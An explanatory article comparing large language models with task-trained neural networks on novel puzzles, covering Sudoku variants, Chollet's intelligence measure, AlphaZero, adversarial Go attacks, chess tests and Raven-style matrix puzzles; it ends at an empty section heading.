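# Large language models and task-trained neural networks on novel puzzles

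## What counts as a novel puzzle and as generality

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For decades, engineers usually trained each network for one task, such as playing Go or reading handwritten digits, and such a network could do nothing else. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very broad data to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. A user can type in a puzzle the model wasn't trained on, and it will at least attempt it.

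Many people see a difference in kind between large language models and task-trained networks. Skeptics reply that the puzzles are less new than they look, that the language models' success is brittle, or that it comes from something added to the model. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the words "novel" and "general", which people on both sides use in several senses.

### One puzzle, given two ways

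A task-trained network is a network whose weights come from training on one task or one family of tasks. Its data, its input format and its output format together fix what it can do. Sudoku shows how. In the small version that *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes, the solver fills a 4×4 grid so that every row, every column and each of the four 2×2 corner blocks contains the digits 1 to 4 exactly once. Here is an easy one:

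```
1 2 3 4
4 _ 2 _
3 4 1 2
2 _ 4 _
```

The second row is missing 1 and 3. The top-left block already has 1, 2 and 4, so its blank must be 3. The second row is then 4 3 2 1, and the fourth is 2 1 4 3.

A network trained on such grids is never given the rules. Its input is sixteen numbers, with 0 for a blank, and its output is sixteen numbers. In training it processed many pairs of unfinished and finished grids, and its weights came to encode whatever regularities lead from one to the other. An LLM takes in text, so someone has to write out the rules and the grid and ask for the solution. Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details* includes a real prompt of this sort, with an explanation of the cell coordinates, a statement that the solution is unique, and a suggestion to look for values that the constraints force.

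Suppose the clues stay the same, but the block rule is replaced with a rule that all four cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right must hold the same digit. The diagonal already has two 1s, so both of its blanks are 1, and the second and fourth rows become 4 1 2 3 and 2 3 4 1. The LLM can be given the new rule in one sentence of the prompt. The network gets the same sixteen numbers as before, so it gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Skill at ordinary Sudoku doesn't help, because the network's input has no place for a rule. An engineer could add one, such as a seventeenth number that marks which of the two rules applies, but the network would then need training examples under both, and it would still fail on a third rule.

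None of this means that the LLM will get the answer right. It means that the LLM can receive the task.

A task-trained network may be far better than an LLM at the task it was trained for. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model, to revise a draft answer repeatedly. After training on 1,000 puzzles, it solved 87.4% of about 423,000 very hard 9×9 Sudokus, while the LLMs in the comparison solved none. Those LLMs are long out of date, but task-trained networks have improved too. The one in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) solved 99.988% of the same test set, also after training on 1,000 puzzles. However, a design that suits one task may fail on another. When Jolicoeur-Martineau retrained the design that did best on Sudoku on 30×30 mazes, it solved none of them. A variant better suited to long inputs solved 85.3% of the mazes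 but did worse on Sudoku.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is when an LLM does a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguished "zero-shot" prompts, which contain only an instruction, from "one-shot" prompts, which add one worked example, and "few-shot" prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. They contrasted these with fine-tuning, in which engineers change the model's weights by training it further on thousands of examples of the task.

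Some of the tests that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 were puzzles they had made up in the hope that nothing similar was in the training data. In one, the model was given a word with its letters cycled round ("lyinevitab") and had to restore it ("inevitably"). GPT-3 solved 3.7% of these with an instruction alone, 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred. It solved under 1% of reversed words, however many examples it got. Since the model mostly failed without examples and improved with them, Brown and colleagues thought it seemed to learn these tasks at test time, though they could not be certain that the training text lacked them.

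They also defined "learning" carefully, leaving open whether the model picks up a task from scratch or recognises one from its training. Later usage is looser. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes LLMs as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations. The distinction matters here because recognising an old task under a new description is a much smaller achievement than learning a new one, yet both can produce the same score.

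### Degrees of novelty

A puzzle is new only relative to something, usually the training distribution, which is the range of cases a system trained on. Cases outside this range differ systematically from the training cases. It helps to separate four distances from the training distribution.

The smallest degree of novelty is a new instance of a known puzzle, such as a Sudoku grid that was not in the training set. A network can fail even at this level. With 1,000 training puzzles and no reshuffled copies of them in training or testing, the network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* solved only 31.6% of the test set, because it had memorised the training puzzles.

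A surface change alters a puzzle's names, symbols or wording but not its logic. A person would hardly slow down if the 4×4 Sudoku above used four animals instead of digits. Whether a task-trained network can solve the altered puzzle depends on the change. Swapping every 3 and 7 in a 9×9 Sudoku keeps the symbols familiar, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's training data already contained 1,000 rule-preserving reshuffles of each puzzle. But animals are not in the network's input alphabet, so it can't process them. An LLM can read all of these versions, so the useful measurement is whether its accuracy drops.

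A puzzle can also be novel because it has new rules in a known format. Sudoku enthusiasts constantly invent such variants, and one website had more than 27,000 user-submitted ones by May 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI (2025) commissioned one in which neighbouring cells along a drawn line must pair an even digit with an odd one, a white dot joins consecutive digits, and a black dot joins a digit to its double. The company's *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) tested the LLMs of the day on 100 puzzles, most of them variants, with the rules written out in words. The best model solved 14% when it had to answer in one go, including 11 of the 15 small 4×4 puzzles but only 2 of the 70 full-size ones. Those scores are now out of date, but the set also shows that a puzzle can require new reasoning even when all its rules are familiar. One of its puzzles, *Ascension*, uses only well-known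 rules, but they interact in a way that forces a deduction its solvers won't have met elsewhere.

In the most novel puzzles, the format is new and the rule is not stated. In the ARC puzzles, for instance, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid.

Real tests don't always fit neatly into one of these. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the Tiny Recursive Model and its predecessor, both trained on 9×9 Sudoku, on 4×4 grids. The rules can be stated in the same words, but the block shape, the set of digits and the length of the puzzle all differ. Neither network solved any of the 4×4 puzzles, and the paper concludes from this that they never learned the rules of Sudoku. That conclusion may be premature, since an unfamiliar input layout could also make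 them fail. A third network, whose architecture treats all symbols as interchangeable, solved 95.46%.

### Chollet's scale and his measure

The 4×4 grids were new to the third network, but its designers knew that Sudoku digits are interchangeable and had built this in. It is therefore unclear whether to credit the generalisation to the network or to its designers.

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, addressed this problem in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), which has shaped the debate ever since. He separates novelty to the system, meaning situations the system has not encountered, from novelty to the developer, meaning situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Only novelty to the developer tests the system alone, because developers can build in what they know about familiar situations. The reshuffled Sudokus, a thousand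 puzzles with a thousand reshuffles each, combine a small data set with substantial human knowledge about which changes don't matter.

Chollet also grades how far a system generalises:

- Local generalisation is handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after plenty of examples. Solving unseen 9×9 Sudokus is local.
- Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the developers could not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
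- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, across many domains. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were biological, with humans as the main one.

Skill at a task does not reveal where on this scale a system sits, because developers can raise skill by adding data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore proposed to measure intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Leaving out some weights and averages, the formula comes to

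$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, including what its developers put there. Experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the shortest solution to the training cases doesn't determine. It is close to zero if the test repeats the training cases, and high if the test needs something they don't supply. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would get equal scores on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

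The full version defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Nobody can compute those lengths in general, so in practice the formula guides test design but does not produce scores. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical reply written as a dialogue, grants that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

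### Efficient is not the same as broad

A more common idea of generality is breadth, the number and variety of tasks a system can perform. A familiar definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) reflects this idea: a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, considers that a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence because, as Chollet argues, enough training data can produce skill at almost anything.

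Some actual systems fit one of these two ideas but not the other. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on the single puzzle in front of it, and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first ARC set. Its designers built in some knowledge of grids, which counts as a prior, but it has almost no experience. It also cannot do anything else. An LLM that drafts contracts, writes software and solves Sudoku variants is far broader because it trained on a large part of what people have put online.

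In its weak form, the claim that LLMs are general means that they can attempt, and often solve, tasks outside any single training task. In its strong form, it means that they learn new tasks as efficiently as people do.

The weak form has wide support, even among people who doubt larger claims. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers used to cite machines' poor learning from a few examples as evidence that humans learn differently, but that LLMs are good at learning this way. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, accepts in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that LLMs are more general than algorithms built for one task, such as chess or Go. But he rejects the strong form, because people generalise to a far wider range of tasks after seeing far less text.

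ARC Prize comes close to the strong form in its definition of AGI, a system that matches human learning efficiency on problems that it has not seen and its developers did not anticipate. High scores alone can't establish that. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions of its benchmark. Those scores show great skill, but the formula divides skill by experience, and the main question is what counts as experience. If an LLM's early training on general text is equivalent to a person's evolution and childhood, then only experience with the new task should count, and a model that picks up a rule from one prompt looks very efficient. If all that text counts, the same model looks very inefficient. Chollet tries to get around this problem by building puzzles that need only knowledge that young children already have, such as objects,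 basic spatial relations and small numbers. This evens out the knowledge that the test requires, but not the amount of experience that people and LLMs needed to acquire it.

### Three standard objections

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. Such a search finds copies but misses variants. Chollet and colleagues report a subtler case. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC puzzles as bare arrays of integers, and in its working it named the colours that ARC assigns to those integers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They infer that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, though they could not say how much it helped. This material can help even if the private test answers never leaked,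 because a puzzle of a familiar type is less novel than its designers intended.

Brittleness is a different complaint, that a system succeeds but then fails after a change that shouldn't matter. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which Chollet co-wrote, describes developers fixing failed prompts one at a time, then seeing the fixed prompts fail again after small rewordings. It is fair to judge task-trained networks by the same standard, and the zero on 4×4 Sudoku shows extreme brittleness.

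Finally, the help may come from outside the model. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. One harness, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second ARC set from 31% to 54%, according to Chollet and colleagues, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Such a gain is easier to credit to the model if the harness only prompts it to check its answer and try again than if the harness contains code written with ARC in mind. Ng points to help given earlier, when developers produce data for a chosen field or build simulated environments in which a model practises a narrow set of tasks. By test time, the effects of this training are in the model's weights, where an outsider can't see them.

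### Questions for any test

Readers can mostly tell what a study means by "novel" and "general" from what the system trained on, how it identified the new task, and what changed between training and test.

The answer to the first question shows how much of a system's skill may come from what its developers supplied. For the second, a system may get fresh training on the task, worked examples, a rule stated in words, or nothing, and succeeding with less help is the greater achievement. The third is hard to answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language systems, found little agreement on which kinds of generalisation matter, and proposed recording for every experiment what shifted in the data and at which stage. For a network trained once on Sudoku, a shift can occur only between the training puzzles and the test puzzles. An LLM goes through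 several rounds of training, so a puzzle can be new to the last round but familiar from the first, and outsiders can seldom inspect enough of the data to tell.

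## Game-playing networks and changed games

Games make it easy to see what changed between training and test, because their rules are exact and an experimenter can change one thing at a time. The best-known task-trained networks were also trained on games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own) by playing against itself, and it beat a champion program at each.

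### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are noise.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, trying out continuations on an internal board. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and that value counts towards the moves that led there. The search visits promising moves most often, and the program chooses each move with probability proportional to its visit count.

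The network then learns from the search. Suppose it gave a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 400 of its 800 simulations on that move. Training pushes the 10% towards 50%. Once the game is over, training also pushes the value of each position towards the actual result. If the network's outputs are $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$, the search's visit shares are $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result is $z$, the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

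$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p}$ is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets. AlphaZero repeated this loop for nine hours and 44 million games of chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

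### One method, three networks

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the training method, but each trained network plays only one game.

The chess network can't play shogi or Go, partly because its inputs and outputs are built for chess. It takes in a stack of 8×8 grids and has outputs for 4,672 conceivable moves. Shogi needs 9×9 grids and 11,259 moves, and Go needs 19×19 grids and 362 moves. The chess network can't take in a shogi position, and it has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board, which shogi allows.

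Engineers supply the rules as ordinary code, and the network doesn't learn them. This code works out the positions during the search, recognises the end of the game and sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. If the engineers edited it to ban castling, AlphaZero would stop castling without any retraining. But its probabilities and values would still come from training on ordinary chess, so it would misjudge positions in which castling matters. If they changed the code so that the checkmated player wins, the search would correctly score any checkmate it reached, while the network's values for all other positions would favour the wrong player.

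The network does generalise to unseen positions. Chess has roughly $10^{43}$ positions, so 44 million games cover almost none of them. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured the extent of this generalisation in a network with no search and no code to block illegal moves. They trained it to copy Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions from ordinary games. In ordinary test positions, it always chose a legal move. On the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, 96.45% of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal.

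The quality of its moves did not hold up as well. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best in 94% of ordinary positions and 89% of the shuffled starts, but in only 14% of the positions with extra knights. So its ability to move pieces correctly carried over further than its ability to choose good moves. Knights still moved normally on all these boards, and the only way to give the network a different rule for them would be to retrain it.

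Even a different board size can justify a separate network. The May 2026 release notes for KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaZero's design, still direct users to specially trained networks for 9×9 boards and for boards larger than the standard 19×19.

### Altered Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, one of the leading game-learning methods of the time, on the standard version. They then changed the layout and tested it without further training. One version of A3C got only the picture, while the other also got data marking out the objects. Their own system, the Schema Network, trained on a smaller Breakout and faced the same changes. These are the average scores:

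| Change | A3C, picture only | A3C, with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Brick group that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The raised-paddle experiment doesn't prove that such networks learn only a fixed routine, though people often cite it as proof. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so nobody can tell how much the changes reduced its performance. The scores also varied enormously from game to game, and the 0.60 has a spread of about 20 points either way. Still, A3C did far worse than the Schema Network under every change, even though the table reports the average of A3C's best two training runs out of five.

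The Schema Network is not a language model, and it predates all the LLMs in this comparison. It learned small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and planned its moves from them. Those rules still held when the layout changed, so it could make a new plan. Its designers had supplied the idea that the world consists of objects, which is a substantial prior in Chollet's sense. Even so, its results show that the failure on altered layouts comes from one way of learning a game and is not common to all systems built before LLMs.

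### Superhuman Go programs and unusual play

In Go, players take turns placing stones and remove any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network solely to beat it.

The attacker started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because a beginner would never beat KataGo at full strength, the attacker first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The first successful attack made KataGo pass too early, which a simple fix prevented. Training against the fixed version produced a more unusual attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, quietly surrounds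 the ring and captures it.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical lost game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

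The positions were new to KataGo only because it had learned from games against itself, in which rings of this kind seldom mattered. The rules and the board were unchanged.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun starting a small share of training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other alternately for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. For the third, they built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer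 to test whether the usual type of network caused the weakness. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

Most of these attacks were variations of the ring that differed in its size and the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a human defender, but the networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

This weakness is not limited to task-trained networks. Tseng and colleagues note that LLMs also fail badly against inputs designed to break them. An attacker that trains for thousands of processor-days looks for the worst case, which is a much harsher test than a shuffled starting position. The Go results do show that a network can play a game at a superhuman level and still fail to learn something about it that a novice picks up in minutes.

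### A network that adapts without language

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is an exception to the pattern so far, in which networks were rigid until language models came along. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes the agent, which has no language pretraining. It learned entirely by acting in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than $10^{40}$ different tasks.

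A task sets a goal, a landscape and some rules about objects. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The task can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. The agent gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

This arrangement produces the adaptation because no fixed routine works across so many tasks. Training therefore rewards weights that use the early attempts to gather information and the later ones to exploit it. At test time, the agent learns through its memory while its weights stay frozen, as they do when an LLM learns from its prompt. On hand-written tasks kept out of training, the agent improved within minutes, at a pace comparable to trained human players. The team found that this ability depended on the type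 of memory, on choosing training tasks at the edge of what the agent could do, and on the number and variety of tasks. Other researchers have applied the same idea to small language tasks, such as obeying invented commands.

AlphaZero's chess network and the Adaptive Agent were both trained by reinforcement learning, without any human text. Only the Adaptive Agent, which trained on a vast family of games rather than a single one, can pick up a new rule. This suggests that much of the adaptability people credit to language comes from breadth of training.

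But the Adaptive Agent's test tasks are all new combinations of familiar kinds of objects, goals and rules, which XLand's designers had provided for. The agent receives its goal in a small artificial language that cannot express "checkmate", so chess cannot be set as a task. An LLM can at least receive the rules of almost any game as text, which is probably its main advantage here.

### Language models on familiar and scrambled chessboards

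In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested how well LLMs use the ordinary rules of chess in increasingly unusual positions. They used 500 positions that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 that arise after ten random moves by each side, and 500 in which they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. Each prompt gave the position in standard notation and asked for the strongest move.

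The table shows how often two models from around the start of 2026 answered with an illegal move. It also shows how much they lost per move on average, in hundredths of a pawn, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal | Gemini 3 Flash: cost | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal | Claude Opus 4.6: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
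| After random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, a free AlphaZero-style program, with two seconds per position. It made no illegal moves, and its average loss across the three sets was 25. At chess, the specialized program still outperforms the language models by a wide margin, which grows as the positions get stranger.

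Leela's perfect legality record is little evidence of what its network has learned, because programs of the AlphaZero type get their legal moves from code. The network of Mészáros and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because it had no such code, and about 90% of its moves were legal even on boards crowded with knights. Those boards differed from the ones given to the LLMs and were perhaps easier, since a side with 15 knights has many legal moves. Even so, a small network trained only on chess seems to have generalised the rules of chess better than these two LLMs did.

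Pleiss and colleagues also set the LLMs to their lowest reasoning levels. When they raised the reasoning effort of an older reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5, from minimal to moderate, its moves lost 72% less value on average. On scattered positions it still lost about three pawns' worth per move, after writing some 17,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each one. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that scattered positions may simply be harder as well as less familiar. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the rise in illegal moves. All these models now have stronger successors, so the figures reflect the state of LLMs in early 2026.

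### Altered and invented games

A change of rules can also leave the game essentially the same. The computer scientist Abhijit Mahabal described a variant to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in which bishops and knights swap both their starting squares and their ways of moving. This is ordinary chess with two names exchanged, but o1's response described the change as adding a fresh layer of complexity. Mahabal then added, at the suggestion of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that the two pieces would also swap shapes, which makes the game identical to ordinary chess. The model produced 1,406 words of strategic advice, as though it were a new game.

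The statistician Andrew Gelman reprinted the exchange in a blog post, *Retroactively Validated Hype*, and readers tried the puzzle on newer models. One reported that GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, spotted the trick immediately. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode and corrected itself in its thinking mode. This reader also pointed out that the puzzle was by then on the internet, where a model could have found it. A few conversations with no count of successes are weak evidence, but they do suggest that o1's mistake was not a fixed limit of language models.

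New games make a better test. The blogger Taylor Gordon Lunt, who doubts that LLMs can do what he calls deep thinking, invented three for *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. Fantastical Chess resembles chess, Shove resembles Go, and Hugs and Kisses resembles Connect 4, but each differs enough that skill at the original shouldn't transfer. Four OpenAI models played all six games against each other, a program that moves at random, and five human beginners, who counted as one player. On every turn, the prompt gave the LLM the rules, the past positions and the legal moves.

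The models did no worse at the invented games than at the classic ones. Lunt had expected them to do worse, because they couldn't have memorised any strategy for the invented games. GPT-5, the strongest of the four, scored 13 points out of 15 at the classic games and 14 out of 15 at the invented ones. The people scored 14 and 9.5. This was a pilot of 90 games, in which GPT-5 met each opponent once per game and most opponents were weak, so the difference between 13 and 14 is not meaningful. But these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model depended on having seen a game before.

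Complexity mattered more. The people beat every opponent at chess, although Lunt puts them all below a rating of 1,000, or beginner level. They also finished ahead of GPT-5 at Fantastical Chess. Lunt describes models that gave pieces away for nothing and missed wins one move away.

### Is playing many games badly a form of generality?

Skeptics say that playing many games badly is not generality, and Lunt's tournament supports their view. A program that moved at random also played all six games and scored 8 points out of 30, ahead of GPT-3.5's 5.5. Being able to take part in every game does not make that program intelligent. Pleiss and colleagues similarly found that, on scattered chess positions, the moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 at minimal effort were no better than random legal moves, even when illegal moves were excluded.

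The usual reply, that a specialist couldn't make even one legal move in a game it hadn't trained on, is mostly right if the specialist is just a network. AlphaZero's chess network has no way to take in a Shove position or express a Shove move. But making legal moves is weak evidence of an LLM's advantage, because AlphaZero gets its legal moves from code, the random player needs only a list of them, and Lunt gave the LLMs the same list. When Pleiss and colleagues gave no list, LLMs at low effort often failed to make a legal move in a game that they must have met countless times in training.

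A better reply would point to GPT-5's skill above the random baseline. It won nearly all its points in three games that had not existed when its training ended, given only a description of them. No AlphaZero-type network does that. To get one to play Shove, an engineer would have to write the rules in code, set up new inputs and outputs, and have the network play itself. AlphaZero played more than 20 million games against itself for each of its three games. The resulting network would very likely beat GPT-5 easily, so the skeptic is right about the level of skill. But the defender is right that the LLM needed little new experience to reach its own level. This counts in the LLM's favor under Chollet's measure, unless all the text it learned from is also counted as experience.

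Lunt makes another objection that seems to me stronger than the one about playing badly, but it concerns learning rather than breadth. His human players blundered early in the invented games, worked out what had gone wrong and came back to win, while the models kept to the same obvious strategies throughout. AlphaZero improves over millions of games, and the Adaptive Agent over a handful of attempts. Lunt's players had only one game against each opponent, too few to show whether an LLM improves with practice. Games that don't disclose their rules, such as those of ARC-AGI-3, can't be played at all without that kind of improvement.

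## Matrix puzzles and letter-string analogies

A matrix puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the puzzle's rules from the other pictures and usually chooses the answer from eight candidates. The best-known matrix puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Psychologists use them to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

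The example below describes each picture with three numbers, which stand for the shape's number of sides, its size and how dark it is.

```
(3,2,1)   (4,2,2)   (6,2,3)
(4,5,4)   (6,5,5)   (3,5,6)
(6,1,2)   (3,1,3)      ?
```

A person taking the test would see the pictures themselves, starting with a small, pale triangle. Every row has a triangle, a square and a hexagon, so the missing shape is a square. Size doesn't change within a row, so the missing size is 1. The shade gets one step darker with each cell, so the missing shade is 4. The answer is (4,1,4).

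### A network trained on a million matrices

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether a network could learn to solve such puzzles from the pictures alone. They wrote a program that generates each puzzle by first picking one to four rules. Each rule combines a relation, such as a progression, with a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute, such as colour or number. The program then picks values that obey the rules, sets the other attributes, often at random to distract the solver, and draws the pictures. This gave the team 1.2 million training puzzles and exact control over how the test puzzles differed from them.

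Their best network, the Wild Relation Network, scores one candidate at a time. It combines the candidate with the eight given pictures, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and compares the pictures in pairs. If $X_k$ is the set of nine lists that includes candidate $k$, the candidate's score is

$$s_k = f\Big(\sum_{y,z \in X_k} g(y,z)\Big)$$

Here $g$ compares two pictures and $f$ turns the sum of all the comparisons into a score. Both are small networks that learn from the training puzzles, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. The designers chose to compare pictures in pairs, and this helped a great deal. The Wild Relation Network solved 62.6% of the ordinary test puzzles, compared with 42.0% for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and 12.5% for guessing.

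Barrett and colleagues then retrained the network several times, each time leaving something out of the training puzzles. The table compares its accuracy on new puzzles like those it trained on with its accuracy on puzzles containing what was left out.

| What was new in the test puzzles | Puzzles like the training set | Puzzles with the new element |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% |
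| Pairs of familiar rules that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or shades outside the training range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The puzzles use ten sizes and ten shades. For the last row of the table, the training puzzles used only the lower half of each scale and the test puzzles only the upper half. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, even though the rules were the same. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive the unfamiliar values, which would make this a problem of vision as much as of reasoning. Because some test sets may be harder than others, they also warn against comparing test scores between rows; the gap within a row is more informative.

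Getting better at familiar puzzles didn't close that gap. When the team also trained the network to name the rules in each puzzle, its score on ordinary test puzzles rose to 76.9%, but its score outside the training range slipped to 15.5%. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reports that a later network of the same general type, trained on a million similar puzzles, reached 98.0% on the ordinary test puzzles in this set.

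### Choosing an answer without seeing the puzzle

A network can also get a good score because of a fault in the test. To check for this, Barrett and colleagues trained a network on only the eight candidate answers, without the rest of the puzzle. It scored 22.4%, above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the candidates alone contained some information about which answer was correct.

RAVEN, another large set of computer-generated matrices, gave away much more. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, explain that its makers produced each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right answer. For the puzzle above, the candidates might have been:

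```
(4,1,4)   (3,1,4)   (5,1,4)   (6,1,4)
(4,2,4)   (4,3,4)   (4,1,2)   (4,1,5)
```

Among the candidate answers, the most common number of sides is 4, the most common size is 1 and the most common shade is 4, so anyone can find the correct answer by combining these values, without looking at the matrix. A corrected version called I-RAVEN balances the candidates. It might offer every combination of 4 or 6 sides, size 1 or 2, and shade 4 or 5, so that each value appears four times and counting them doesn't reveal the answer. High scores on the original RAVEN are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

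Networks trained on the corrected set still show the weakness that Barrett and colleagues found. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) removed every puzzle with a progression from the training data and then tested networks on progressions. The best network, a small text-processing one trained from scratch on written descriptions of the pictures, averaged 92.6% on the rules it had trained on and 47.0% on the missing rule. When Li also removed arithmetic rules, accuracy on the missing rules fell to 31.5%. Both scores on missing rules are above chance, so some of the training carried over. But in the simplest layout, the network got 96.9% of the individual numbers right on the missing rule and still chose the right candidate only 45.3% of the time, because the candidates often differ by just one or two numbers.

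### GPT-3 solves matrices as text

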